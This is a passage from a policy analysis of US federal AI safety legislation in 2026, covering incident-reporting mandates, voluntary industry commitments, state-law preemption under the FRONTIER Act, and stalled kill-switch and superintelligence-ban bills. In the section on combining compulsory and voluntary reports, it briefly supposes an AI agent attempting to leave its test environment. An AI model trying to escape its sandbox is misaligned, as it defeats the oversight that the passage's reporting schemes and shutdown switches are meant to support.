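That is hard to find out from documents each company designs for itself. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) found that companies' safety reports use different sections, measurements and categories of risk, which makes comparison exceedingly difficult. For example, one company might report that attackers got past its safeguards in 3 percent of attempts, while another reports that they succeeded in 26 percent of sessions. If a session allows ten independent attempts, the two products are equally secure:

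1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 26 percent.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that developers of frontier models rarely report results on standard tests of responsible AI, though doing so would make comparison easier.

Neither S. 2938 nor the FRONTIER Act would fully solve this problem. The results of the standardized tests under S. 2938 could stay secret, and the FRONTIER Act would let each company choose its own tests, so readers could still face the problem of the 3 and 26 percent. NIST could write a common reporting format for companies to adopt voluntarily. Even if only the safest companies adopted it, the format would be useful, because customers might become suspicious of the rest.

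Voluntary promises also don't bind companies that never make them. Microsoft and Amazon have no obligations under the accord, and neither does a start-up that trains its first frontier model next year. Companies that stay out can still be careful. Microsoft lets CAISI test its models, and both companies scored at least 60 percent on the 2023 commitments. The greater danger is a company that refuses every such arrangement. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible companies for harm done by the least responsible. Careful companies therefore have a commercial reason to want a law that covers all companies.

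### The case against a mandate

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, warned in the same article that sweeping reporting rules would burden developers and produce information nobody needs. He preferred to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. His objection applies much more strongly to a rule for every business that uses AI than to the federal bills, which cover a small number of developers. CISA's estimates for its cyber rule imply a cost of about $12,000 per report. Even if an AI report cost ten times as much, 100 reports a year would cost $12 million, a small sum for companies that spend billions of dollars on computing. Audits and continuing assessment would cost more, and narrowing the list of reportable incidents wouldn't reduce that cost.

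Thierer also worried that reports would invite lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, replied that a company can use its reports to show a court that it acted responsibly. This is true if the company reported a weakness and fixed it, but if it then did nothing for six months, the report would help the plaintiff. Some protection for reports, narrower than the use restriction in H.R. 9477, would address Thierer's concern better than Jeanmarie's argument does.

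A law could also lock in standards too early. Even Wang and colleagues, who criticize the 2023 commitments, acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and pursue goals other than reducing their legal risk. The case for waiting is fairly strong for tests of loss of control, because experts don't yet agree on what to measure, but it is weak for reporting, because the theft of a model's weights will be worth reporting whatever researchers learn about testing. Congress could require companies to report what they found and how they tested, and leave the choice of tests open until better ones exist.

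Another way to keep standards flexible is to let the industry write them. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the task force, might let the companies set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security. The U.S. securities industry has one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for brokers and can fine or expel them. But federal law requires most brokers to belong, and a government agency that Clayton used to lead approves its rules. Without a similar law, an AI self-regulatory organization could not punish a company that quit.

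The Frontier Model Forum fears that a broad reporting duty would discourage early warnings. Such a duty might also lead companies to look for fewer problems. Suppose an additional test costs a company $1 million, and the early detection of dangers is worth an average of $2 million per test. Without a reporting law, the company runs the test. If the test has a 5 percent chance of revealing something reportable, and a report costs the company $60 million in lawsuits and lost sales, the law adds an expected cost of $3 million and the company skips the test. If legal protection cut the cost of a report to $10 million, the expected cost would fall to $500,000 and the company would run the test. Requiring the test would also work, provided officials could tell a serious test from a token one.

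Large companies may cope with a mandate more easily than small ones. An OpenAI executive made this point about stronger security rules in California, and some people suspect that Anthropic wants strict rules for the same reason. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by requiring audits and frameworks only from larger companies, but that exempts some developers whose models may be just as dangerous. Public funding for small developers' audits would avoid that compromise. A voluntary system can also favor large companies. Zuckerberg drafted the accord, and its signers will meet regularly to update the standards, while a smaller competitor would have no part in those meetings.

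The most worrying objection to a mandate is that the government may not be able to run it well. CAISI is small, has gone through several leaders in a year, and has had its publications restricted. A weak agency could approve bad safeguards, leak secrets, or punish companies for political reasons, and the public might wrongly assume that someone competent was in charge. But voluntary disclosure has a similar weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which governments commissioned from a large group of experts, notes that outside checks of safety frameworks remain limited, partly because there are no standardized external audits. Poor government capacity is therefore a reason to start with simple duties, such as reporting thefts, and to postpone licensing, but it is only a weak reason to prefer a voluntary system with so few outside checks.

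### Compulsory and voluntary reports together

The Future Society has proposed a national database that would combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. Companies would have to report high-consequence events, including deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. They could choose to report near misses and ordinary failures. The Federation of American Scientists, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and the Center for Data Innovation have also supported an incident database.

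Combining compulsory and voluntary reporting follows the pattern of aviation, where accident reports are compulsory and a voluntary program protects pilots who admit mistakes. The list of incidents that must be reported can then be short and clear, because officials can learn about less certain cases through voluntary reports.

Alarming but harmless events are hard to assign to either compulsory or voluntary reporting. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody and did not disrupt critical infrastructure, so under The Future Society's examples OpenAI might not have had to disclose it. Reporting a theft of model weights might also be voluntary. Reporting should be compulsory for both, because other potential victims need a warning and companies have strong reasons to hide such events. An AI agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment could go in the voluntary system.

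Legal protection should depend on the same distinction between serious events and near misses. If companies could gain protection by calling a serious event a near miss, they would do so whenever the classification was in doubt. NASA's program avoids this by excluding accidents from its waiver. An AI program could likewise deny protection when a company reports an event on the compulsory list only through the voluntary channel.

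Voluntary reports would still be less common in AI than in aviation because, unlike a pilot with a license to protect, an AI company that hides a near miss today risks nothing under federal law. A company might report anyway if other companies shared useful warnings in return. The agency could encourage this by giving detailed warnings first to companies that contribute and releasing general lessons to everyone later. It would have to share urgent warnings with every company immediately, because withholding them could hurt the customers of companies that don't contribute.

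Neither federal reporting bill takes quite this approach. The FRONTIER Act would need the smaller change. Its compulsory list is already short, so Congress would just have to add a voluntary channel and a use restriction that applies only to that channel.

### Where companies and advocates stand

All six signers accept outside audits in principle, and the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. The signers disagree about how soon to do this and how far to go.

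Anthropic wants the most from government, including a power to block dangerous releases. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start" and told reporters that how to address AI's "very real risks" was still under discussion. OpenAI has asked Congress to require CAISI testing before release, with published results but no government veto. In November 2026, it also wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its own stricter requirements were slowing its releases. A company in that position benefits if its competitors must meet the same requirements.

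Meta has been warier of binding rules. Zuckerberg also described the accord as a start, and as something "the whole industry could come to", but in July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the EU's AI Act. Google signed the code, but in March 2025 comments on the administration's AI Action Plan, it had urged the government to oppose transparency rules that would expose trade secrets or show adversaries how to get around a model's protections. Those concerns are a stronger reason to keep reports to the government confidential than to oppose reporting.

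The administration's advisers see less need for a law. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the accord showed that companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord aimed to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety research. His colleague Robin Jia was skeptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents.

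Advocacy groups have mostly asked for more openness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump on September 9, urged the White House to publish its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Its signers argued that a process giving the government early access to these models should not be confidential. If the government keeps its rules secret, outsiders can't tell whether a company has followed them.

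## Why has Congress not passed a mandate?

Lawmakers who want a federal mandate disagree about whether it should replace state AI laws, and neither the Speaker of the House nor the president has pressed for one. Senators have used a procedure that lets any one of them stop a bill. Supporters have until January 2027, when this Congress ends and any bill that hasn't become law expires.

### A bargain over state law

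Many Republicans in Congress wanted to override, or "preempt", state AI laws before they had a federal rule to replace them. A 2025 proposal would have blocked almost every state law aimed at AI and put "essentially nothing" in their place, according to LawAI, a legal research group. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

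Representative Jay Obernolte had supported the 2025 proposal. In June 2026 he and Representative Lori Trahan, who favored more oversight of AI, released a compromise called the Great American AI Act. It would impose federal duties on developers and, in exchange, take away some of the states' power over AI for three years.

The draft was 269 pages long and covered topics from workforce training to international standards. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* judged that the rules on frontier models mattered most for many companies. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the largest companies would also face audits twice a year.

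In return, the draft would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws about how people use one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cited a document in which Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

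LawAI described the draft as a true bipartisan compromise that was disliked on all sides. Other House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the much narrower FRONTIER Act.

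### What section 9 would displace

Section 9 of the House text of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for what their own agencies buy.

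The Act covers fewer subjects than the June draft, but its ban on state rules has no end date. The table shows the likely effect on particular laws.

| State provision | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: frameworks and transparency reports | Displaced | Displaced |
| California SB 53: incident reports | Displaced | Displaced |
| California SB 53: whistleblower protection | Displaced, according to Trahan's office | Probably survives |
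| California AB 2013: public summaries of training data | Displaced | Probably survives |
| California SB 942: watermarks on AI content | Partly displaced | Probably survives |
| New York RAISE Act: frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports | Displaced | Displaced |
| New York RAISE Act: disclosure statement required to operate | Displaced | Probably displaced, as a form of registration |
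| How long the ban on state rules lasts | Three years | No limit |

Whistleblower protection probably survives under the FRONTIER Act because section 9 covers reports by a developer, not by its employees. The training-data law probably survives because it isn't about catastrophic risk.

All of this depends on the meaning of the word "new". California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new, because they took effect in January 2026, and that section 9 therefore does not affect them. A developer would reply that "new" means anything beyond what the federal Act requires. The sponsors' stated aim of uniform national standards supports the developer's reading, but a lawsuit over the word could take years, so Congress should delete or define it.

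Section 9 could also leave a gap between state and federal rules. It has no start date, so it would apply as soon as the president signed the Act, but developers would have a year to publish their first federal frameworks. If he signed it on March 1, 2027, California would lose its power to enforce its framework rules that day, and the federal duty might not begin until March 1, 2028. Congress could avoid this gap by displacing each state duty only when the matching federal duty begins.

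Section 9 also protects developers that the rest of the Act doesn't regulate, because its ban on state incident reporting covers safety incidents involving any "AI model", with no compute threshold. If someone stole a specialized biology model trained with 10^24 operations, the FRONTIER Act wouldn't require the developer to report the theft, and no state could require it either.

Read literally, the section also lets states require safeguards but not inspect them. A state could order developers to build a shutdown switch into every model, because that isn't disclosure, auditing or incident reporting, but it could not make them let an inspector test the switch. A state could get around some of these limits by setting rules for its own purchases, such as buying AI only from companies that agree to send it incident reports.

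### The administration and the states

President Trump has tried to restrict state AI laws without waiting for Congress. On December 11, 2025, about a week after the defense-bill attempt failed, he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them.

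An executive order can't displace a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid regulation based on one, or a court ruling that the state law is unconstitutional. States also kept legislating despite the threat. New York finished amending its RAISE Act three months after the order, and Illinois enacted its own law in July.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a national AI law. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the framework would set a "minimally burdensome" national standard and displace state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, and their control over where companies build data centers. But the White House argues in the framework that states should not regulate AI development, because it is "an inherently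 interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security.

Industry money has gone to the same cause. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by AI investors and executives, planned to spend millions of dollars against the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act.

### One rule or many

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to a bill summary cited by Ripon Advance. For incident reports, the patchwork is not much of a burden so far, because California, New York and Illinois copied most of their definitions from one another and a company can send much the same report to all three. Even if all 50 states required a separate report, reporting an incident would cost a frontier developer only about $600,000, based on the roughly $12,000 per report that CISA's estimates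 imply.

The sponsors' argument about conflicting rules is stronger. One state might require a company to publish test results that another state required it to keep secret for security reasons, and the company could not obey both. The risk grows as more states pass their own laws. National security is also a good reason for federal agencies to lead on testing, since no state has their classified knowledge of weapons.

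Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He said the June draft would turn the minimum set by state law into a federal maximum. He also said that states have protected families from technology companies while Congress stalled. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

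Carson's argument is stronger against section 9 than against the draft he was criticizing, because the draft would have returned the states' powers after three years. Under section 9, states could act on a newly discovered danger in the three subjects only if Congress changed the law. But three years may be too short. The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors would start work about 18 months after enactment at the earliest, so Congress would have at most a year and a half of evidence about them before a three-year ban on state rules expired. Five years would be a more sensible limit.

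Others object mainly to how little the federal government would do in return for preempting state laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, liked the June draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The FRONTIER Act's incident reporting rules mostly meet that test, because they cover thefts of model weights, which state laws don't, and set much higher fines. They don't meet it during the act's first year or for smaller models.

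LawAI took a middle position, arguing that Congress should not pass the June draft as written but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

Congress could also get most of the benefits of a single rule without banning state rules. The three states can already accept a suitable federal reporting system in place of their own. A federal law could require every state to accept the federal report, which would leave companies with one form and one deadline. States could still require reports of incidents that Congress had left out. This wouldn't satisfy people who oppose any state regulation of AI development, but it would address the complaint about duplicate paperwork.

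### No vote before the election

The dispute over state law can't be the only obstacle, because S. 2938 doesn't displace state law and hasn't passed either. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, the bill's sponsors, wrote to congressional leaders in September 2026 to ask for a vote, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about the dangers of AI. The senators wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough," according to Solender.

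Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess, and he told CNN on September 13 that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Some House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). The Speaker has great influence over which bills reach the House floor, although 218 members can force a vote by signing a petition.

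On September 14, President Trump posted that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX". He also suggested that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry. Given those views, he might veto a mandate, so Republican leaders have little reason to spend time on one.

Supporters were also divided among many proposals. Members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), and there was wide disagreement within each party (Touchberry, 2026, *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*). A draft by Senate negotiators went further than the FRONTIER Act in some ways (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws.

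Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, had been negotiating an AI safety bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but the talks had stalled by September 29. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Cruz as saying that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the end of the Congress.

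### The bill Cruz blocked

Later that day, Cruz blocked a different bill, Senator Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which was so new that it had no number. Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual debate and vote but fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

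Warner's bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical and security standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. The bill provides for safety standards, which S. 2938 does not, but its normal reporting deadline is ten times as long as the FRONTIER Act's.

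Cruz objected that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He preferred a role for "independent judges". He also objected because he wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and he said Congress should not legislate hastily or in a closed manner.

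His first objection has some force, given how abruptly the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June. But a right to a prompt court hearing would address that concern more directly than having no law. The complaint about haste is also fair for a bill without a number, but less so for S. 2938, which was then exactly a year old.

The Senate never voted on Warner's bill, so the objection doesn't show how many senators opposed it. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to pass over determined opposition. Republicans held 53 seats, so a bill with every Democrat's support would still have needed 13 Republicans, and a Republican bill to preempt state laws would have needed seven Democrats. Each party therefore has something to trade, which is why negotiators keep returning to preemption.

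The same day, the president and six technology executives signed their voluntary accord at the White House. Johnson praised the companies' principles and pledged that Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel", but didn't commit to legislation. When reporters asked why technology leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." On the Senate floor, Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for the largest stock offerings in history would put safety ahead of their share price.

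Republicans were divided over self-regulation. Hawley argued in *The Washington Post* that day that national security required mandatory testing before release. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, suggested starting with some kind of certification and rules the industry thought it could follow.

### Shutdown switches and a ban

Other bills would control AI systems more directly. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, the sponsor of H.R. 9477, want to require AI companies to include a "kill switch" in their systems that a person can activate. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed an AI Emergency Button Act and sought unanimous consent for it, but the Senate blocked the bill in mid-September (The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)).

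These bills would work best alongside a reporting or monitoring rule because, as with the Hugging Face break-in, a switch is of little use until someone notices the problem.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Reason* magazine argued in November that the ban would make some of today's AI illegal. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

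These proposals compete with the testing and reporting bills for attention, but the two approaches are compatible. The government would need tests to recognize a banned system, and reports to learn that someone had built one. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that none of the Kennedy, Sanders and Hawley bills had a timetable for a vote.

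### Where the bills stand

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| S. 2938 (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Introduced September 2025; not passed |
| H.R. 9477 (Moran) | Introduced June 2026; not passed |
| H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Introduced July 2026; not passed; Trahan is preparing a new version |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft; the FRONTIER Act grew out of it |
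| Warner's AI Safety Board bill | Blocked on September 29 |
| Cruz and Klobuchar's bill | Talks stalled in September |
| Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act | Blocked in September |
| Lieu and Moran's shutdown bill | Not passed |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Introduced September 2026; not passed |

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The updated text could change Section 9.

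This Congress ends at noon on January 3, 2027. Lawmakers could still attach a proposal to a larger bill before then, but any bill that hasn't passed both chambers will expire. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, where it will get a new number and start again in committee.

*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats are set to control both chambers in January. They will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor, so Johnson and Cruz will lose much of their power to delay a mandate. Maria Cantwell, who has proposed continuous testing against federal standards, is the Commerce Committee's top Democrat and would be the natural choice to lead it. Lieu has privately suggested a bipartisan select committee on AI in the House.

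Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted. Republicans can therefore keep asking for limits on state law in exchange for a mandate. New York's and Illinois's rules take effect on January 1, so by the time the new Congress meets, Republicans will be asking Democrats to displace three state laws in effect instead of one.
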